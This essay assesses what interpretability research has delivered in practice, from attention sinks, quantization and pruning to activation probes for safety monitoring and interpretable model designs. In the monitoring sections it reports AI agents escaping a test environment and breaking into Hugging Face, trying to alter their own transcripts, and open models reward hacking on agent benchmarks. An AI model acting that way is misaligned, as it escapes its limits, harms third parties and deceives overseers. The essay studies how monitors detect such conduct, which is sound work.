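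weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (e^(learned number) + sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens)

If the learned number is 5, the three irrelevant tokens in the example get about 2% of the weight between them and the other 98% goes to no token, so the head no longer needs to put spare weight on the first token.

Alibaba's Qwen team used a gate instead, in models such as Qwen3-Next. The model multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the current token, so it can reduce the output of a head that has nothing to contribute. This also removed most of the attention sinks. But the team arrived at the design by training and comparing dozens of gated variants, and chose it as much for its better results as for its effect on the sinks. The sinks help explain why the gate works, but studying them may not have led the team to it.

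Vision models had a similar problem. A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In 2023 researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria noticed bright specks in maps of these models' attention, often on patches of plain sky or wall. The activations there were unusually large and held information about the whole image rather than the patch. The models seemed to be using uninformative patches as scratch space. When the researchers added a few blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose, the specks disappeared and the maps became more useful for tasks such as locating objects. Meta has since used registers in its own image models.

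### Eight-bit numbers and a few enormous activations

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Storing each parameter in one byte (8 bits) reduces this to 70 gigabytes, so a company may need fewer graphics cards. Doing the calculations in 8 bits as well means rounding the activations, which at first made large models much less accurate.

Tim Dettmers and his colleagues found in 2022 that the reason was a few positions in the activation vectors with values far larger than all the others. A simple 8-bit scheme divides the range up to the largest value into 127 steps on either side of zero. If the activations are 0.3, −0.5, 0.8 and 60, each step is 60/127, or about 0.47, and the first three numbers become 0.47, −0.47 and 0.94. Without the 60, the steps would be about 0.006 and the rounding would hardly matter. Since the large values kept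 appearing in the same few positions, the researchers could handle those positions in 16 bits and everything else in 8. The method saved nearly half the memory with almost no loss of accuracy, and it is now a standard option in free software for running open models.

Other methods vary the precision from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues describe several that give more bits to layers that change the activations a lot or contain unusually large weights. One estimates which layers need high precision by projecting each layer's activations onto the model's vocabulary and comparing the resulting words. The baseline for all these methods is a direct test, in which a developer lowers the precision of one layer at a time and measures how much worse the model gets.

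### Smaller caches and fewer layers

StreamingLLM discards old tokens in every head. But some heads, called retrieval heads, retrieve information from far back in a text. Zhang and colleagues explain that researchers can identify these heads and keep their caches complete, while limiting the other heads to a cache of fixed length. In the example model, a full cache for a document of 100,000 tokens takes about 13.1 gigabytes. If half the heads keep the whole document and the others keep only 2,004 tokens, the total falls to about 6.7 gigabytes, and the model can still retrieve a detail from the first page.

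This is useful for a model that already exists. A developer building a new one can get a similar saving without identifying any heads, by training it from the start with some layers restricted to recent tokens. Google did this with Gemma 3, and OpenAI did it with gpt-oss. The model then learns to do long-distance retrieval in the remaining layers.

Engineers have also tried removing whole layers. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so a layer that adds very little may not be needed. A measure called Block Influence compares the vectors that enter and leave each layer using their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when they point in almost the same direction. A layer that turns the vector (10, 0) into (10.1, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.999, while a layer that turns it into (8, 6) has a similarity of 0.8, so an engineer would remove the first layer before the second. Removing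 8 of 32 equal layers saves a quarter of the memory and computation that the layers use.

The alternative to Block Influence is to remove layers and measure the effect directly. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose 8 layers out of 32, too many to test. But an engineer could remove the layer whose loss does the least harm and repeat until eight are gone, which takes only 228 tests. This is slower than using Block Influence but still practical.

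A small contribution can still be important. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which switching off 0.13% of a model's neurons, chosen because they responded to particular languages, destroyed its ability to write in several languages. Another found that some models depend heavily on a few "super experts", subnetworks whose removal ruins their reasoning. An engineer who prunes a model and tests it only on common English questions could miss such damage. Nvidia has released small models made by pruning larger ones, but it trained them again afterwards to recover the lost quality, which takes more computation.

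Some researchers use similar measurements to make training more efficient. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that fine-tune only the neurons or attention heads that matter most for a task, sometimes less than 1% of the model, and often do as well as full fine-tuning. One of these methods relies on the finding that the top 1% of a gradient's components can account for 99% of its size. LoRA, the light fine-tuning method from the steering comparisons, is the natural alternative because it also trains few parameters and doesn't require finding the right neurons first.

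### How much credit interpretability deserves

These cases differ in how much anyone had to understand before changing the design.

| Design change | What researchers examined | Another way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| H3, Hyena and hybrids | A copying circuit, then small tasks based on it | Older recall tests; trying different mixtures of layers |
| Learned sinks and gates | Which tokens receive attention | Comparing variants in training runs |
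| Registers | Attention maps and the size of activations | Adding spare tokens and testing the result |
| 8-bit calculation | The largest activations | Lowering precision one part at a time |
| Smaller caches | Which heads fetch distant information | Restricting some layers from the start |
| Removing layers | How much each layer changes the vector | Removing layers one by one |

Only the first change drew on an explanation of how several parts of a network work together. The others mostly came from measuring one quantity and noticing something odd. Such measurements still involve looking inside the model, and they often saved engineers a lot of trial and error. This pattern supports Google DeepMind's advice to begin with simple methods, but gives little support to the argument that a complete map of a network deserves funding because it will make models cheaper.

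Engineers who work by trial and error also need ideas about what to try. An engineer who has never seen an attention sink has little reason to add an extra number to the softmax sum. It is impossible to know how long the idea would have taken without such observations, but they probably led to some designs sooner. Zhang and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about practical uses, write that it "remains unclear" whether mechanistic interpretability is indispensable for any task.

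Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues make a similar assessment from inside the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They list faster inference, better training data and components with a more understandable structure as possible benefits of interpretability, citing H3 as an example of the last. But they acknowledge that developers still generally train and debug modern systems with techniques that don't rely on understanding their internals. They argue that a method can be worth developing even if it doesn't immediately beat its rivals, as long as it comes close and has room to improve.

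### A wider measure of influence

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the successes, so Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues tried to measure interpretability's influence on language research as a whole in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of those published at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, and every paper that these cited or that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom worked on subjects other than interpretability, and read the titles and abstracts of several hundred influential papers.

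Researchers read and cite interpretability work. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from that year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. In a survey with 138 respondents, 60% of those who worked on other subjects said that interpretability gave them research ideas, and only 9 of all respondents said that it did not affect their work.

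Because citations are often little more than polite acknowledgement, Mosbach and colleagues looked for stronger influence in 456 papers that the database Semantic Scholar classed as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third of those outside interpretability proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias and choose examples for prompts. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential research in the field mentions interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

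The survey results are similar. Most respondents thought that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Of the five areas in the survey, respondents thought interpretability mattered least for the engineering of large language models, where about 47% called it somewhat important and 31% unimportant. By comparison, 72% called it very important for research on bias.

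These results probably overstate the influence of looking inside models, because Mosbach and colleagues included any research that aims at a deeper understanding of language systems, even if it studies only their behaviour. The results may understate that influence in other ways, since the starting set left out the big machine learning conferences, and much mechanistic work appears there or on company blogs. Most survey respondents were academics. About 41% were PhD students, and only one was an industry practitioner who didn't do research, so the survey is weak evidence of what engineers at AI companies use.

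One respondent objected that the questions covered only whether interpretability was useful, not whether it was the best use of limited time and money. An experiment would answer that better than a survey could. Two teams with equal budgets could try to reduce the computation the same model needs, with only one team allowed to examine its internals. The other would be limited to changing the design and measuring the results.

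## Do internal monitors and scientific discoveries earn their keep?

A company can also benefit from interpretability without changing a model. It can read the model's activations to detect misuse and mistakes, or search a scientific model for knowledge its builders lack. The commercial evidence is strongest for monitoring, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all use probes for it. The claims of scientific discovery are newer, and most come from Goodfire and its partners.

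### Why a probe costs so little

A developer who wants to know whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack can have a second language model check the conversation, but that model has to process all of the text again. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this can double the cost of the conversation if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe instead uses the activations that the first model already computed to produce its response.

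Llama 3.1 8B's activation at each position holds 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token. Passing one token through a second copy of Llama takes about 8 billion multiplications, roughly one for each parameter. The probes that companies use are more elaborate, but they are still much smaller than a language model and add almost no delay.

The saving has to outweigh the work of setting up the probe. Someone must collect labelled examples and train the probe, and must do it again for each new model, because a probe works only on activations from the model it was trained on.

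### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because a student or a security engineer may ask almost the same question as an attacker.

The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the activations for a large set of these didn't fit in the memory of the team's chips. Training on long prompts also cost 22 times as much. But probes trained on short prompts failed badly on long ones. An ordinary linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks accompanied by a large amount of code.

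The linear probe failed because it averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score +3, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A prompt with 50 tokens of each kind averages 0.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens that is otherwise harmless, the average is about −1.9997, and the probe misses them.

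A probe could use the highest token score instead of the average, but a long prompt has many more chances to produce a falsely high score. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, the probe will flag about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens. One of the team's single-token designs flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The design that the team selected for further tests computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so one odd token matters less but a short harmful passage still counts. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to test about 2,500 designs. The best of these did about as well as the selected design.

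These are some of the results, in percentages. The overall error also includes other kinds of prompt. It weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.04 |
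| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.38 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, short prompts only | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a prompt | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.18 |

In the paper's main results, the selected probe is slightly less accurate than Flash and more accurate only than the smaller Flash-Lite, although one caption describes the new probes as better than language models. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash, so the small loss of accuracy would be worth it for most purposes.

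A developer can also combine the two in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. Suppose Flash costs $1,000 to check a set of prompts. The probe could check the same set for less than 10 cents. According to Kramár and colleagues, a cascade can make fewer errors than Flash alone for about a fiftieth of the cost, or $20 here. Error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, which would cost about $80.

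The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking isn't reliable. The researchers also plotted the cascade's results on their test data after trying many thresholds, which may make it look slightly better than it is. The main comparison leaves out a small text-only classifier trained on the same examples, which would also be much cheaper to run than Flash. None of the classifiers, including the language models, reliably handled prompts designed to get past safeguards.

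Even so, this is some of the best evidence for any practical use of interpretability. The researchers compared their probes with a serious baseline, and they report that the findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The probe's advantage was its lower cost, as it was no more accurate on its own than the best language model.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors

In 2025, Anthropic described a similar arrangement called constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations for attempts to get help with dangerous weapons. They increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

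*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs less computing. A probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a larger classifier, which combines its output with the probe's. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% and the refusal rate on real traffic at 0.05%. For a service that costs $100 million a year to run, the safeguards would add about $1 million, compared with $23.7 million for the first version. Refusals would fall from about 3,800 per million requests to about 500.

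Probes are not the only reason for this improvement. Screening everything with a small classifier and checking only the suspicious cases saves money whether that classifier is a probe or a text classifier. The new system also reads each answer together with its question, which the old one did not. Anthropic reported these figures about its own system, but it would have little reason to run a probe on all its traffic if the probe didn't help.

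OpenAI uses activation probes as the first of several layers of monitoring for its models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the monitored model's reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can read a whole transcript before deciding whether a person should step in. OpenAI applies this system to all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and to its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent.

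OpenAI tested the new system on records of the July incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. A replay is an easier test than a new incident, because the engineers built the system knowing what had happened. In a live case in September, though, a model in training reached the open internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither result shows how much the probes contributed, since the models and agents in the later layers may have been mainly responsible for both alarms.

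### The sums for a paying customer

These three companies built monitors for their own models, while Goodfire sells them. In October 2026 it introduced a monitor for customers of Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses. By Goodfire's figures, monitoring 1,500 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for using a language model as a judge. The monitor caught 94% of the bad sessions and flagged 8.7% of the safe ones.

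A false alarm rate of 8.7% sounds tolerable, but most sessions are safe. Suppose that a customer has 10,000 sessions and 1% of them are bad:

bad sessions caught = 100 × 0.94 = 94

safe sessions flagged = 9,900 × 0.087 ≈ 861

Only about one alarm in ten is real. If a person spent three minutes on each of the 955 alarms, the review would take about 48 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost about $1,910. Having the judge read all 10,000 sessions would cost less, at $1,553. The judge would also raise false alarms, so a buyer needs to know its error rates as well as its price to compare their value.

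The customer could instead send only the flagged sessions to the judge. Running the monitor on all 10,000 sessions would cost $340, and running the judge on the 955 flagged sessions would cost $148. The total of $488 is still less than a third of the cost of running the judge on every session, although the judge might wrongly clear some of the 94 real cases.

Whether the customer saves money overall depends on volume. Without the second check, the saving per session is

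($233 − $51) ÷ 1,500 ≈ $0.12

If setting up the monitor costs $50,000 (an assumed figure), the customer recovers this after about 412,000 sessions. With the second check, the saving falls to about 10.6 cents per session and the customer needs about 470,000 sessions. A company with 100,000 sessions a day would recover the cost within a week, while one with 1,000 a day would need well over a year and might have changed its model by then.

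The monitor's price is about a fifth of the judge's, a much smaller gap than the more than 10,000-fold difference Google reported. Google compared only the cost of computation, while a customer presumably also pays for running the service. A cheaper judge would narrow the gap further.

### What a monitor might see that a reader can't

Goodfire argues that its monitors are better as well as cheaper. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers found a direction that accompanies cheating by using the difference of averages on simple invented programming examples. On internet text, the direction responded most to passages about gaming a metric, including one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests.

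Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by a language model reading the agent's written reasoning. That would be a benefit a cheaper language-model judge couldn't match. It matters more as models get better at controlling what they write, and Goodfire notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter their own transcripts.

However, the rate of 50 to 96% depends on a broad definition of cheating, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a solution from memory when told to work it out. A customer might not care about some of these behaviors, and a monitor that flags most attempts doesn't help much in choosing which ones to read. The extra cases that the probes find are useful only if a careful person would agree that they are cheating.

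Scale is a better argument. Goodfire points out that Anthropic's investigation of its own security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. At the prices in the Baseten example, reading that many would cost about $75 million with the judge and about $16 million with the monitor. Transcripts vary widely in length, so these are rough estimates, but few companies would willingly pay either amount. If the realistic alternative to a probe is checking a small sample, the probe's advantage is that it also covers the transcripts outside that sample.

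### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to stop personal details such as names and addresses from passing through its AI systems where they shouldn't. Goodfire built it probes that mark each token containing such details. The probes use features from a sparse autoencoder, although in the academic comparisons probes built on such features usually did no better than ordinary ones.

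Mark Bissell and Myra Deng of Goodfire discussed this kind of work on the podcast Latent Space. Conditions at Rakuten were harder than in most research because its customers write in more than one language and Goodfire couldn't train the probes on their private messages. Goodfire trained them on synthetic messages instead, and the probes then had to work on real ones.

Personal data is a good subject for a probe because a company has to check every message, and a delay of even a second would annoy users. But there are already strong alternatives to probes. A simple text search will find most telephone numbers and email addresses, and software companies have sold small text classifiers for names and addresses for years. A probe has to beat these cheap tools as well as a large model acting as judge. The case does show that a big company outside the AI industry found a use for probes on ordinary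 business data.

### A better model or a cheaper safeguard?

Most of a monitor's benefit comes from making safety cheaper. It doesn't raise the model's benchmark scores or add to its knowledge, because the model's answers stay the same unless the monitor blocks one.

Refusals are one exception. When Anthropic's safeguards refuse 500 harmless requests per million instead of 3,800, customers get a more useful product, even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

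Goodfire suggests that developers use the probe's alarms to find faulty training tasks, such as a programming problem that nobody can solve without cheating, and repair them before training continues. This should produce a better model even if the probe's score is never used in the reward.

Even if a company won't release a model without a monitor, a cheaper monitor is usually worth only the money it saves, because the company could have released the model with a more expensive one. Suppose a model earns $50 million, a language-model judge would cost $5 million, and a probe that works equally well costs $100,000. The probe is worth $4.9 million to the company. It would be worth more only if the judge were so slow or expensive that the company would have had to cancel the release.

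### Reading biology out of Evo 2

Scientific discovery is a more ambitious use of interpretability. A model trained on DNA or blood samples may have learned patterns that no scientist has noticed, and interpreting the model might reveal them.

Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and found features for structures that biologists know well, including the boundaries of the coding parts of genes. One feature responded to DNA that viruses had inserted into bacterial genomes. Goodfire reported in *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (August 2025) that the model represents bacterial species on a curved surface, where the distance between two species roughly matches how closely they are related.

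The researchers could check these findings against existing gene catalogues and family trees. Evo 2's training data didn't mark where genes begin and end, so the matches with the gene catalogues are good evidence that the model had learned real biology and that the tools could find it. The match with the family trees is weaker evidence, because Evo 2's developers had inserted tags naming an organism's lineage into training sequences. All of these matches concern facts biologists already knew. A new discovery would be a feature that matches nothing in the catalogues and that a laboratory experiment then explains.

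Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of Arc, went further in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), saying that Goodfire's tools had let his team "extract novel biological concepts" that were speeding up its research. He didn't name the concepts, and he was a partner speaking in a funding announcement. His statement suggests that scientists find the tools helpful, but it can't substitute for a scientific result.

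### The Alzheimer's markers

The stronger claim concerns a model built by Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain disease. The model is meant to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that float freely in the blood and the chemical marks on them. Its predictions don't have to reveal what they are based on. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), which reproduces Goodfire's announcement, says Goodfire found a new class of Alzheimer's markers inside the model. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data.

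Goodfire reports that the model depended heavily on the lengths of the DNA fragments. The company then built a simple classifier from those lengths and says the classifier also worked on a separate group of patients.

The explanation based on fragment length is more convincing than a label on a feature, because someone can measure fragment length without any AI, and a test on new patients could have failed. If the explanation holds up, a clinic could also use a short formula in place of a large model, and a regulator could examine the formula.

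But independent researchers still need to confirm the finding. The length of DNA fragments in a blood sample also depends on how a laboratory stores and processes the blood. If the samples from patients and healthy volunteers came from different clinics, a classifier could learn to tell the clinics apart, just as an X-ray model can learn to read a hospital's tag. Testing a second group of patients rules this out only if their samples don't have the same problem. Researchers would also need to show that the marker appears early enough to be useful, that it distinguishes Alzheimer's from other kinds of dementia, and that it adds something to existing blood tests.

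Cancer researchers have studied the lengths of DNA fragments in blood for years, so a statistician with the same samples could have tested length as a marker for Alzheimer's without looking inside a neural network. Interpretability may have contributed the idea of looking at length. That could save a lot of time when there are thousands of possible markers, but nobody has compared it with an ordinary statistical search of the same data.

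### Who is paying?

Goodfire has raised a lot of money, but that shows what investors expect the company to earn later. There is no public figure for its revenue, or for the share that comes from monitors or scientific work. The funding announcement also mentions a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, which might bring in fees or mainly data.

Goodfire built Silico as a research platform for its own staff and now sells it to others, with versions for language models, life sciences and robotics. It costs $1,000 a month, according to the show notes for *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam. At that price, 100 customers would bring in $1.2 million a year, and 12,500 would bring in $150 million, the amount investors put into the company in February 2026. Large contracts could raise revenue quickly, but outsiders can't see how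 many there are.

Probes benefit Google and Anthropic by lowering their computing bills, without the companies having to sell the probes. So the best-supported commercial use of interpretability so far saves money for companies that already run very large models, but produces hardly any revenue that an outsider can count.

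## What interpretability costs, and who gets the benefit

Probes are the cheapest interpretability tools. Building a feature dictionary for a large model, explaining a circuit, or training a model designed to be readable costs far more in both computing and skilled staff. Whether that spending gives a developer a lead depends on how easily its rivals can use the results.

### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

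Anthropic's early work on feature dictionaries in 2023 used a one-layer toy model with 512 neurons. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes the same kind of work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A sparse autoencoder learns from a large sample of activations. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model, but it used 3 billion for Kimi, about half as much text as English Wikipedia. It saved activations from only one layer, which still took up about 33 terabytes after compression.

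At 100 tokens per second, this would have taken about a year. Goodfire's engineers instead modified SGLang, a free program for running large models efficiently, so that it copied out the activations without holding up the model. Each machine, with eight graphics cards, then processed 14,000 tokens per second:

time on ten machines = 3 billion ÷ (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds, or about six hours

That is about 480 hours of graphics card time, which would cost about $1,440 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have needed close to a week on the same machines, or about $40,000 at that price. The computing was cheap only because the company employed people who could rewrite the software.

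Covering a whole model takes much more storage. Kimi has 61 layers, so saving the same sample from all of them would take about 2,000 terabytes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a free set of dictionaries and related tools, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which are smaller than Kimi. Building it involved storing about 110,000 terabytes of data, more than 3,000 times as much as Goodfire's sample. The tools have over a trillion parameters in total, while the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion.

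A developer also has to repeat the work when the model changes. Google DeepMind had already released such tools for Gemma 2, but a dictionary fits only the activations it was trained on, so Gemma 3 needed new ones. The team also built tools for the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 3. A company that updates its model every two months would have to refit its tools, or at least check them, six times a year.

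### The work that people still do

A dictionary is of little use until somebody works out what its features mean, and circuits take even more work. OpenAI researchers spent roughly a day on each of three circuits in small models they had trained specifically to be easy to read. They picked circuits that seemed simple, such as one that determines whether the model closes a piece of text in a Python program with a single or a double quotation mark. At a day each, explaining 20 such circuits would take a researcher about a month.

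AI now does much of the labelling. Goodfire automatically labelled the features it found in Llama. Guide Labs, a startup that builds interpretable models, trained a model to mark the concepts in more than a trillion tokens of text, far more than people could have labelled. In October 2025, Goodfire published advice on using AI agents for interpretability research, which it was already doing.

Agents have done less well at the harder task of finding out why a model misbehaves. In Anthropic's contest to find a planted fault, for example, agents that couldn't see the training data usually failed. Automatic labels can also be wrong, so somebody has to check the important ones. None of these studies measured how many hours of expert labour the agents save. Agents have probably made it much easier to produce explanations, but have done less to make it easier to find out which ones are true.

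### Models that predict through named concepts

One way to avoid this work is to build a model that is readable from the start, as Guide Labs does. The company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led the study of false cues in image models. Its Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

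An ordinary language model converts its final vector directly into a score for each possible token. Guide Labs inserts a "concept module" before that step, as Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, explain. The module estimates which concepts are present and rebuilds the vector from a learned direction for each one. Steerling-8B's version has three parts:

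rebuilt vector = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known concepts are about 33,000 labelled topics, such as gradient descent or Mediterranean cuisine. Guide Labs marks where they occur in the training text and trains the model to detect them. The model also learns roughly 100,000 concepts that nobody named in advance. The residual contains whatever information the concepts leave out.

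The last step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. In an invented example, the score for "basil" is 4.0, with 2.0 from known concepts such as Mediterranean cuisine, 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the residual. A developer who didn't want the model to write about cooking could turn the cuisine concept down and calculate how the score would change.

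This is an advantage over a dictionary fitted after training, because the model has to use the concepts to make its prediction. The concept module is also trained with the rest of the model, so there is no separate tool to refit. But an ordinary transformer determines which concepts are present, so the module can show that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score for "basil" without showing why the model detected that concept in the text.

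A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. This is too pessimistic about the last step, where the contributions add up exactly. But the objection is fair for the earlier steps, where the model could reach a decision in some other way and then express it through plausible concepts.

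### What the readable model gives up

Guide Labs argues that this design has only small drawbacks. For *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company trained models with and without the concept module, across about a thousandfold range of training compute. It tested both the usual next-token design and a diffusion design, which fills in blanks in a block of text. The module reportedly added a small penalty that stayed fixed as the models grew. It makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's.

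A small penalty in loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, can still require a lot of extra compute. For next-token models with the module, Guide Labs found that

loss = constant × (training compute)^−0.070

Suppose that the module makes the loss 5% higher than an ordinary model's at the same compute. To catch up, the readable model needs

1.05^(1/0.070) ≈ 2.0 times as much compute

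The exponent is Guide Labs' own figure, but the 5% penalty is an assumption. With a 1% penalty, the readable model would need about 15% more compute. If the penalty is fixed, the compute multiple is the same at every size, but the added cost grows with the price of the training run. Doubling the compute adds $1 million to a $1 million run and $500 million to a $500 million run.

The study doesn't settle whether the penalty is fixed. The exponent for ordinary next-token models was −0.060, so the models with the module seemed to improve faster as compute increased. Madsen and colleagues warn that this is probably an artefact, because the concept module dominates the smallest models (about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million) and makes them unusually bad. Their small-scale results predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, about 4% higher. They present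 this as a close match, but by the same rough arithmetic, making up the difference would take about 1.8 times the compute.

The comparison with other companies' models is also Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary with the same title as the paper:

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
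| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B is ahead of models with comparable compute budgets. It beats two of the three models trained with about twice its compute. The third, LLaDA, scored 10 points higher than Steerling and is the most similar to it, since both are diffusion models. The table can't isolate how much the concept module lowers scores, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. Those differences can affect scores a lot. OLMo 2, for example, scored 7 points higher than Llama 3 with about a quarter of the compute. A fairer test would compare Steerling with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data.

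### Does a bigger model become easier to read?

Guide Labs reports that its own designs become easier to understand as they scale, although most people expect larger models to be harder to understand. Four measures of readability improved with more compute: how accurately the module detects concepts, how well it separates known concepts from discovered ones, how much of each prediction comes from concepts, and how closely the words a concept promotes match its label. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger models were better at detecting and separating concepts, while more training data mainly improved the match with the labels.

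The measures leave room for doubt. The share of a prediction that comes from concepts is

(known + discovered) ÷ (known + discovered + residual)

where each term is the size of a contribution, ignoring its sign. For "basil" this gives 3.5 ÷ 4.0, or about 88%, which is also Steerling-8B's average. But the share would be the same if known concepts contributed nothing and discovered ones contributed 3.5. A high share therefore doesn't show that concepts with human labels account for most of the prediction. Guide Labs also tried removing the residual, which would have raised the share to 100%, and kept it because the model without it was noticeably less capable. So at that point readability did have a price.

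Steerling-8B separated known from discovered concepts better than one forecast predicted, but much worse than another. It scored 1.55, where lower is better. The forecast based on compute alone predicted 2.16, while a second forecast, which treats model size and data separately and fits the small models better, predicted 0.62. In its summary, the company describes the separation as better than expected, which is true only of the first forecast. The separation also worsened sharply during the last third of pretraining.

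Steerling's readability gave no better control over its output than an ordinary prompt did, at least after pretraining. Madsen and colleagues tried to make the model write about 72 random concepts. Steering scored 1.07 out of 2 for including the concept, and prompting scored 0.91. But steering made the text worse, and prompting had the better combined score (1.16 against 1.02). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The company later added steering to the model's training to address this.

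Adebayo (2024) makes a stronger claim about safety in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay he updated in March 2026. He says that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful answers cut the rate of those answers from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. If other researchers confirm this, it will be a good argument for such models, because fine-tuning is a serious baseline. But a model that still gives harmful answers 29% of the time would need other safeguards too.

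### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

The concept module makes only a model's last step readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation readable (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so a researcher could follow them.

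The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, it removed as much of the model as it could while the rest still performed well. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark opened the string, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head later finds that mark and copies its type.

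The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model estimated the depth of nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A readable model may therefore help researchers find faults in ordinary ones, though the team didn't compare this method with testing the ordinary models on long lists.

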